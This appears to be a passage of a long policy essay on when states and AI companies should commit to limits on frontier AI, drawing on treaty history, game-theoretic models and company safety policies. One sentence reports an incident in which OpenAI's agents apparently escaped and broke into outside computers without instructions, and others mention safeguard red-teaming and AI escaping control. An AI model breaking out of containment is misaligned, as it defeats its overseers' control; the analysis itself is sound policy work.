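Treaties can also provide for regular review conferences, where members discuss how the agreement is working while their obligations continue. This removes the deadline, but members may fail to agree on any changes. At the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1980 review conference, for example, they couldn't even agree on a final document. If an AI treaty relied on such conferences to lower its limit on computation, one member could keep an outdated limit in place by objecting.

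A training agreement could reduce the incentive to race by limiting new chips and data centres as well as training runs, because members would then have less computing power to prepare with. But limiting chips and data centres would impose costs on many companies that never train frontier models, and governments would find it harder to accept than a limit on training runs alone.

### How long should the terms last?

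The first limits under the Kyoto Protocol lasted five years and the second eight. Harstad treats the choice of length as a balance between uncertainty and the hold-up problem, in which countries invest less as new talks approach. A longer period makes this happen less often, but its limits are more likely to stop suiting the conditions. The period should therefore be shorter when uncertainty is greater and longer when the hold-up problem is worse.

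As a simplified example, suppose each new round of talks costs a country 50 because it has put off investments, while the loss from outdated terms starts at zero after each round and grows by 4 a year. If the period between rounds lasts T years, the average annual cost is 50/T + 2T, which is lowest at five years. If the loss grows four times as fast, the best period is two and a half years. If each round costs 200 instead, the best period is ten years.

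In Harstad's climate model, the commitment period should have a fixed end only if the shocks are large enough. The required size doubles when clean technology costs twice as much. It is about 44% smaller with two countries than with ten, because each country keeps more of the later benefit from its own investments. This favours a shorter period for an agreement between the United States and China than for one with many members.

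Rapid progress in AI quickly makes terms outdated, which favors a short commitment period, but slow investments, such as those in chips with built-in monitoring, favor a long one. Harstad's results suggest that if members choose a short period, they should make the limits stricter, so that countries still have a reason to invest in ways to operate within them.

### Strict terms until members agree on new ones

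Harstad argues that countries can do better by keeping strict limits in force until they negotiate new ones than by letting their commitments expire. The existing limits would then still apply if the talks failed, which changes which investments improve each country's bargaining position.

Suppose two countries with equal bargaining power would gain 100 in total from a new agreement. Before negotiating, each could spend 8 on inspection equipment and safety research, which would add 10 to the total. If the old limits expire when talks fail, each country would then get 20, whether or not it had invested. The countries would therefore split the extra 10 equally. Each would have to spend 8 to gain 5, so neither invests.

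Now suppose strict limits remain in force if talks fail. A country that has invested can tolerate them fairly well, so its fallback is 30, compared with 10 for a country that hasn't. Investing alone raises a country's payoff from 50 to 65, or 57 after subtracting the 8 it invested. The other country then gets 45, but it can get 52 by investing too. Both therefore invest, and each ends up with 52 instead of 50.

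A country can strengthen its position by preparing to race when the limits expire, or by learning to live without larger training runs when they stay in force. Harstad points out that under the second arrangement, countries would repeatedly promise very strict limits and then relax them, which observers may mistake for broken promises even if everything is going to plan.

The arrangement works only if countries would keep to the strict limits after talks failed. A country that could withdraw with four months' notice would not feel bound by them for long. The limits may also suit one side better than the other. If they froze an American lead, the United States would have little reason to relax them, and China would foresee this and refuse to sign. The parties could agree in advance that the limits would rise slowly if talks remained deadlocked, but that would help a country that wanted to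 race and was willing to wait.

### Deciding when to relax a limit

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, considers when countries should relax an agreed cap on the computation used to train AI. It assumes that China and NATO's members have signed the agreement, some weaker states haven't, and no member can switch off another's chips. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them specifies the conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and would end. Their terms on ending commitments mainly cover members that want to leave before then.

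Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means the condition lets members relax the cap only when the risks have fallen enough, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. The next three are whether the condition preserves states' freedom to decide for themselves, whether it can be verified, and whether it has a precedent. The table gives Finke's ratings.

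| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Freedom for states | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
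| Members set the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but Finke concedes that nobody knows how best to measure it. In one example, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none found a way to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, its members would have raised the cap too soon.

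A condition based on the absence of incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. The condition would also have to exclude minor incidents, since one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025. Even a long period without incidents would provide little evidence about more powerful systems that the treaty had prevented anyone from building.

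Finke recommends starting with the cap and choosing the conditions later, because no condition is good enough yet. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

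The plan lets governments act before they agree on what would make AI safe. But it favors any member that wants the cap to end, since that member can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Keeping the cap in force until members agree on conditions would solve this, although a government that feared a permanent cap might then refuse to join.

Five years is also a long time to keep the same cap. If training keeps becoming about three times as efficient each year, a developer could do as much with the permitted computation in five years as it could with 243 times that amount today. To keep capabilities roughly constant, members would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. They could write this reduction into the treaty and vote to change it if progress turned out faster or slower, so that the cap would keep falling if they deadlocked.

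A cap that falls automatically would make compliance more expensive each year. It would also rely on a forecast of training efficiency, and a country that had stopped its largest training runs might object if efficiency then barely improved. Members could base each reduction on measured progress instead, but companies would have to reveal their training methods to make the measurement accurate.

### Why four months' notice?

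Finke would also let members withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke reasons that if a previously far-behind state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke chose four months because developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about that time. The notice period is shorter than most and would be at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study.

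The calculation assumes members couldn't detect or prevent the outsider's chip purchase. If they could track large shipments, they would have more warning and could agree on a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A four-month notice period for withdrawal protects members against an outsider, but also gives them less warning when one of them wants to race. Requiring extraordinary events to justify withdrawal may not help much, because arms control treaties generally let the departing state judge whether such events have occurred. A safer rule would require a year's notice and allow a faster exit only if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large data centre. The United States and China would still have to trust those inspectors with a decision that each might consider vital to its security.

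### Commitments that wait for a trigger

States can also sign now but apply the limits only after a particular event or test result. Many AI companies' safety policies already contain such "if-then commitments", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, its developer would strengthen security and monitoring.

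In the worked example, signing now with a trigger that always worked would be worth 28, the same as waiting if there were no risk of losing the chance to agree. States would bear the burden of the limits only if they needed them. But if the trigger misses a real danger, or detects it too late, more than about 11% of the time, states would do better with limits that start now and that they can leave after losing 5. If the harm is 1,000, the trigger has to work more than 99% of the time to be the better choice. Governments should therefore be much more cautious about relying on triggers for catastrophes than for ordinary harms.

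*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would require audits of models developed with more than a certain amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft, and its management of risks. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Companies that passed the audits could continue, so the treaty would restrict development less than a general pause if most models turned out to be safe.

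The proposal leaves open the political problem of who decides what is unacceptable. An American company would have to stop work after a decision that Chinese experts helped make, and vice versa. If each country could veto a pause of its own companies, the network could stop a company only when that company's government agreed, which is when the network is least needed.

Computation is easier to measure than danger, but experts disagree about the right threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would require members to review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that governments may need to revise thresholds every couple of months. Few treaties have changed that quickly, so members would probably have to delegate the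 decision to a technical body.

A compute threshold well above today's largest training runs wouldn't give governments much time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for training runs above a critical size, reports that the computation used to train leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years. At that average rate, developers would reach a threshold ten times as high as today's largest training run in about a year and a half. Governments that signed such a treaty would have to build most of its inspection system before the limit applied to anyone.

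Tests of what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but they are less reliable. Small changes in how testers phrase their questions can alter the results considerably, and the results can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model unable to answer questions about biology is probably not a biological danger, but that answering them doesn't show it could help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

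Such a trial might take months, and governments would have to decide whether development could continue in the meantime. If it continues until someone proves that the model is dangerous, the company gains by prolonging the dispute. Halting development until the company proves that the model is safe would give a rival government a reason to reject the evidence. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who in 2023 proposed a treaty with a cap on computation, want developers to bear the burden of proof. That is the better rule when the danger could be catastrophic, but the treaty would need a deadline and an independent panel to stop governments from using the rule against foreign competitors.

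Even an undisputed trigger can come too late if the response is slow. Suppose inspectors needed a year to put limits into effect. If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the trigger would have to be set at tasks about an eighth to a third as long as those that signal serious danger. Because task length is a rough guide to danger, governments would want an even larger margin and would then have to accept limits on models that still seemed fairly harmless.

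Governments could reduce this problem by attaching different obligations to different triggers. After an early warning, such as a model completing week-long software projects alone, companies might have to register their chips and admit inspectors. They would have to stop the largest training runs only after a more serious warning. A false alarm at the first stage would do little harm, and the inspectors would already be in place by the second.

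Accidents can also serve as triggers, but governments may disagree about what happened. If a treaty had required a pause whenever an AI system broke into outside computers without instructions, the escape of OpenAI's agents in the spring of 2026 would seem to have qualified. But the US government could have blamed poor containment at one company, and China could have demanded a pause only in the United States. The treaty would have to specify who investigates, how quickly they must report, and whether an accident in one country also restricts the others. Governments can settle these questions more easily before an accident, when none of them knows whose company will cause it.

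## When companies should bind themselves

A company can restrain itself much faster than a state can join a treaty. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic did not need a parliament's approval, but it could also end the delay at any time, and it let smaller internal research continue.

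### What can hold a company to its promises

A statute binds a company most firmly because a public authority enforces it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The company still decides much of what goes into that framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, leaves the requirements of SB 53 to a separate document. California may therefore be unable to fine Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has shown it will write one version for the law and another "for real".

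A contract binds a company only to the other party, and is enforced only if that party is willing to sue. An AI company could promise an outside evaluator access to its systems and agree to pay damages if it withdrew that access, but an evaluator that hoped to be invited back might not sue.

Charters bind companies even less. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the charter mainly protects directors who choose restraint. Anthropic's board can also change the company's safety policy after consulting a group of trustees.

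Investors may object to restraint that costs them money. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after it went public, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that its shares were up 8% after the news. That rise is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a longer delay in which a rival took Anthropic's customers.

### Agreements between rivals

States can agree to limit AI without breaking competition law, but companies may not be able to. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the problem under the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements, but they condemn others outright, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output. If a court condemned a joint slowdown outright, the companies' safety reasons probably wouldn't be a defense. The companies would face less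 legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own pace of development.

A company that slows down alone makes no agreement with anyone, so it faces less antitrust risk than one that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same. US regulators can treat an invitation to collude as unfair competition even if nobody accepts it. The government could remove much of this risk by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by requiring companies to slow down.

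Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow development, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Smaller developers also object. David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute whose model is about six months behind the best, told WKAR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. This is a good argument against freezing every company where it stands, but a weaker one against limiting only the most capable models, since smaller companies could catch up until they reached the limit.

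### Reasons to commit early

Companies that commit early can influence the rules that later bind everyone. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

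Critics call this kind of influence regulatory capture, in which leading companies write rules that protect them from competitors. UA.News reported that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

Early commitments may also win the trust of staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices, an effect he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its "top" is far from safe enough.

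Rivals sometimes follow a company that commits first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with the same promise, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's example seems to have persuaded OpenAI to take a step that required fairly little sacrifice, but persuading a rival to give up a lead is much harder.

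### Reasons to wait

A company that restrains itself may lose ground to its rivals. If its closest rival is six months behind and keeps working at the same speed, the company loses almost a quarter of its lead by delaying six weeks. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, the company also said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

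Early standards can also be poor. OpenAI wants the industry to set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. The company doubled this interval in 2024 because testing so often was making its teams' tests less thorough.

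Finally, a company that sets up its own system may have to change it when the law takes effect. This is more a reason to avoid expensive, hard-to-change procedures than to make no promises. Amodei argues that companies should agree on standards while legislation is pending because AI is advancing faster than legislators can act, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

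### A model of voluntary safety agreements

Regulators who don't know how risky a technology is may punish companies for taking risks that are worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a theoretical model to examine whether voluntary agreements would work better.

Two companies race to complete a fixed number of development steps. The first to finish wins a prize, which they share if they finish together. A safe company pays for precautions in every round, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster. But an unsafe company may suffer a disaster, in which case it loses everything it has gained.

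In the main example, the race has 100 steps, the prize is 10,000, and an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The companies also divide 4 in sales each round, and precautions cost 1. The table shows each company's expected payoff per round.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
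| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a 20% risk, the companies do best if both are unsafe, because they finish sooner. At 50%, both would be better off if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does. At 90%, a company with a safe rival does best by being safe too. In this example, individual and common interests conflict when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, and intervention is needed only in that range.

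Han and colleagues then let companies choose whether to promise each other to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A company that breaks it loses speed as a penalty, which either its rival or an outside institution can impose. Companies that never made the promise are not punished. In a population of 100 companies, those that do badly tend to copy those that do well.

When the risk is low, companies that refuse to promise and take risks openly come to dominate. At intermediate risks, the most successful companies promise to be safe, punish rivals that cheat, and act unsafely if the other side won't promise. Refusing to promise therefore gives a company no advantage over them. When the risk is high, companies act safely even without an agreement.

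Voluntary agreements work better than punishing all unsafe conduct in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment is effective and takes few resources, punishing all unsafe conduct makes companies too cautious, whereas an agreement lets them stay out. When the risk is intermediate and punishment is less efficient, agreements reduce unsafe conduct more. But if penalties are too weak for the resources they take, some companies promise to be safe and then break the promise. A regulator that knew the risk could punish unsafe conduct only where it was harmful, and would need agreements less.

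The model includes only the companies' gains and losses, which is a serious limitation for AI. At a 20% risk, two unsafe companies together earn about 1,400 more over a race than they would have earned in the same time by being safe. If a disaster also did more than about 7,100 in harm to the public, the expected harm would exceed this gain. That threshold is lower than the prize, and a catastrophe could do far more harm. Companies also need time to learn which strategies succeed, and they wouldn't have it if the first disaster was permanent.

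Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreements with ordinary legal contracts. They don't discuss competition law, under which a contract between rivals to develop more slowly might be unenforceable.

### The Seoul promises

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds for intolerable risks, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

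Many companies kept the first promise, though some were late. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025: ten of the original 16 and two that joined after the summit. Musk's xAI published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

It is harder to tell whether companies kept their other promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments to transparency. Google said it had kept them, and no court or inspector could settle the dispute. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so it could loosen them without clearly breaking its word.

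### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. By 1 August, the day before the act's rules for these models began to apply, 26 companies had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the act, and the leading Chinese developers didn't sign.

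Companies that did not sign the European code still have to obey the act, but they must find their own way to show that they do. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies had a strong reason to sign before the rules applied, since waiting would not have spared them the obligations. Meta refused the code but signed the White House accord a year later, which shows that a company may prefer a promise without legal force.

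### Promises that came to depend on rivals

In 2025 and 2026, three leading developers made parts of their safety policies depend on what other developers did. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might not follow its own framework if other companies didn't adopt similar ones. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change first and to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

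Anthropic went furthest in binding itself. Until 2026, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It had already narrowed some of the details by then, deciding in May 2025, for example, that the security standard for its next models need not protect against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy and turned some of its unconditional promises into recommendations for the industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

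Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do leading safety research. This is a serious reason for the change, but Anthropic could have foreseen the problem when it wrote the first policy in 2023. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for careless rivals.

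The revised policy has advantages. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and sets dated safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It reached one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A company may be more likely to keep modest promises within its control than ambitious ones that could make it lose the race, but modest promises do less to prevent a catastrophe.

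### Offers to slow down if others do

Anthropic's current policy contains two conditional promises to delay development. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or that greatly speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
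- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in that case but doesn't promise to.

The second promise also works badly if everyone makes it. If two companies each promise to be as careful as the other, they both keep their promises even if both are careless. To avoid this, they could commit to a specific standard that takes effect for both on the same day, once both have signed. They would need evaluators in each other's companies to check compliance, and probably a government to protect them from antitrust suits.

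OpenAI made an older offer that went further. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival met this condition, so the rival could hardly have relied on the promise.

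It is also unclear how far Anthropic would go if its rivals agreed to stop. In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he wanted to slow down. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Without a clear answer, rivals can't know what they would gain by agreeing to one.

### Sharing profits before anyone earns them

The Windfall Clause, under which a company would give away part of any extraordinary profits, is cheapest to sign while such profits seem unlikely. Suppose a company promises half of its annual profits above $1 trillion. If it has a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, the promise costs it $5 billion on average. At a 50% chance, the average cost is $250 billion, and investors will resist much harder.

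A company that makes a commitment early may try to escape it later. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The new arrangement may be worth more to the non-profit than the old one if profits are moderate, but much less if they are enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for.

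The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained concessions, so OpenAI couldn't simply abandon its promise. A windfall pledge would be harder to escape as a contract with an independent charity that could sue and had no reason to accept less. Han and colleagues point out that the Windfall Clause would need substantial legal infrastructure.

### The joint statement on cryptography

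On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI showed that rivals can restrain themselves together without a treaty. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and moving their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027.

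This was a change for Anthropic, which had published other cryptographic findings in detail in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those attacks did not affect any systems in use. The company became more secretive when the danger became more practical, though no rule required it to.

The companies had good reasons to cooperate on this. Both rely on the encryption that an attacker would break, and they can keep an attack secret without giving up a product that their customers want. They also reported to the same government, which helped them decide what to disclose. A promise to withhold dangerous findings probably raises fewer competition problems than a promise to develop AI more slowly.

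The companies did not agree to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to suspend it, but they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The same argument would apply to a slowdown in frontier training that left out Chinese developers. The statement also included no penalty if one company later published its methods, although the government could perhaps punish that under other laws.

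## What earlier treaties show about timing

Governments have signed treaties on technologies that hardly existed, weapons already for sale, and chemicals already used in millions of refrigerators. These treaties provide a rough test of the models, which suggest that states agree more easily before they have spent much and before they know who will win.

### Agreeing while there was little to give up

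In 1959 nobody knew whether Antarctica held anything worth mining. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them but reserved the right to make their own. Twelve countries had built research stations there, which cost little compared with a weapons programme. The United States had the largest presence, but Americans worried about what the Soviets might do. The historian Peter Beck quotes a New York Times warning that the Russians must not turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania".

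Diplomats finished the Antarctic Treaty in about six weeks, after nearly 18 months of preliminary talks, according to The Antarctic Sun. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets members inspect one another's stations. Article IV leaves every territorial claim as it was, so the countries didn't have to settle their disputes over territory before signing. All twelve original signatories could keep their stations, and the treaty remains in force.

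The Antarctic Treaty didn't deal with mining. By 1969 companies were asking about prospecting, and the treaty's members thought they were much more likely to agree on rules before anyone made a major discovery. They adopted a minerals convention in 1988. It set up a procedure for deciding whether to allow mining, without assuming that there would ever be any, according to *Polar Prospects*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

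Australia and France then refused to ratify the minerals convention, mainly on environmental grounds, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining altogether. They can review the ban from 2048. The convention failed despite being agreed early, but governments probably found it easier to switch to a ban because no company had a mine there.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 while both were spending heavily to reach the Moon and before either had landed a person there. The treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither country had to give up much, because missiles could already deliver warheads more quickly and accurately than orbiting bombs, and the treaty didn't restrict missiles. Both Moon programmes continued. Members can leave with a year's notice, but none has.

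The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile designed to travel partway around the Earth in orbit before it struck. The US government decided that this didn't violate the treaty, since the weapon wouldn't complete an orbit. More recently, the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, but in 2024 it vetoed a UN resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

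A later treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, shows that acting early isn't enough. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to set up an international system to govern mining once mining became feasible. The value of those resources was unknown then and still is. Yet only 17 states belong to the agreement, and none of them can launch people into space. The countries most likely to mine the Moon could already guess who they were, so they had little reason to share its resources, even without knowing their value.

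Governments banned blinding lasers much closer to when armies would have used them. By 1995 a Chinese state company was offering such a weapon for sale, and the US Army was preparing to buy one of its own. Doctors and the Red Cross had described what it would mean for thousands of soldiers to come home permanently blind. In October 1995 governments added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The United States cancelled its weapon the same month.

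The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these sometimes damage eyes by accident. Because the wording was this narrow, governments gave up little by accepting the ban, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since. A comparable agreement on AI would ban a use that few governments want and would not restrict frontier training.

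### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also came early, before scientists could readily move genes between organisms. The United States and the Soviet Union both had biological weapons, but most generals considered them unreliable. President Nixon had renounced the American weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows for future science by banning biological agents according to their purpose instead of listing them. A laboratory may keep only the types and quantities it can justify for protection or other peaceful uses. The convention still covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, so it has stayed relevant longer than a fixed limit on computation would.

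However, the convention included no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government began vastly expanding its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the violations only in 1992.

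The Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections, and its members later tried to add them. They negotiated for more than six years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies without catching cheats. States that sign an AI treaty now and plan to agree on verification later could easily have the same experience.

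The United States survived Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention because it still had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. A country that stopped frontier training while its rival secretly continued might have no such substitute. The convention's easy exit didn't help expose the cheating either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that members may leave with three months' notice and that none has. The Soviet Union could have left lawfully but chose to cheat, perhaps because leaving would have alerted everyone else.

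### Starting with temporary terms

When the United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, nobody knew how much traffic the satellites would carry or which orbit would work best. Comsat, the American company in charge, had just raised $200 million from shareholders. Only the United States could build and launch such satellites for the group, and the Europeans didn't want to accept its terms permanently.

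Intelsat's founding members signed an interim agreement that took effect immediately. They would draw up permanent terms by 1970, when they would know more about the satellite business. In the meantime, Comsat managed the system and held 61% of the ownership and votes. The first satellite went into service in 1965.

Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in 1973, three years late. It limited any one member to 40% of the votes and gradually moved management from Comsat to an international staff. The interim terms stayed in force during the talks, so Comsat kept its majority for those extra years, but the other members still won considerable changes.

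A shared compute pool could start the same way, with a leading country holding most of the votes for a few years and a set date for renegotiation. But other countries would have to worry about what happened outside the pool. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch a French and German satellite only if it didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This encouraged the Europeans to build their own rocket, much as American limits on chip exports have encouraged China to make its own chips.

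The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also postponed a decision about its permanent form. When governments signed it in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and many people expected a dozen more to follow. The five had already paid for their arsenals and could keep them. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and Japan had the industry to build bombs but hadn't done so, and joining meant giving up that option. Before promising never to build nuclear weapons, they wanted to know whether their rivals would join and whether the treaty would hurt their nuclear power companies.

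The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members 25 years to see how it worked before they decided how long to extend it. Membership grew from fewer than 50 states in 1970 to 178 in 1995. Members didn't rush to build weapons as the review approached, although people had feared in the 1960s that a fixed end date would cause this. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and China and France joined the following year. But the end of the Cold War probably explains more of this than the treaty's wording does.

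In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons received promises of a ban on nuclear tests, work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and stronger reviews of the treaty. Governments finished the text of the test ban in 1996, but it still isn't in force, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Once the states without nuclear weapons had accepted a permanent treaty, they had little left to bargain with.

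Shorter extensions might have kept more pressure on the nuclear powers, though they would also have left the treaty's survival in doubt. In a deal between leaders and followers in AI, a follower should likewise be careful about giving up its right to reconsider in exchange for promises that the leader can postpone.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of governments acting before scientists had settled the facts. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments still didn't know what had caused the hole when they signed the protocol, and strong evidence that CFCs were responsible came within weeks of the signing.

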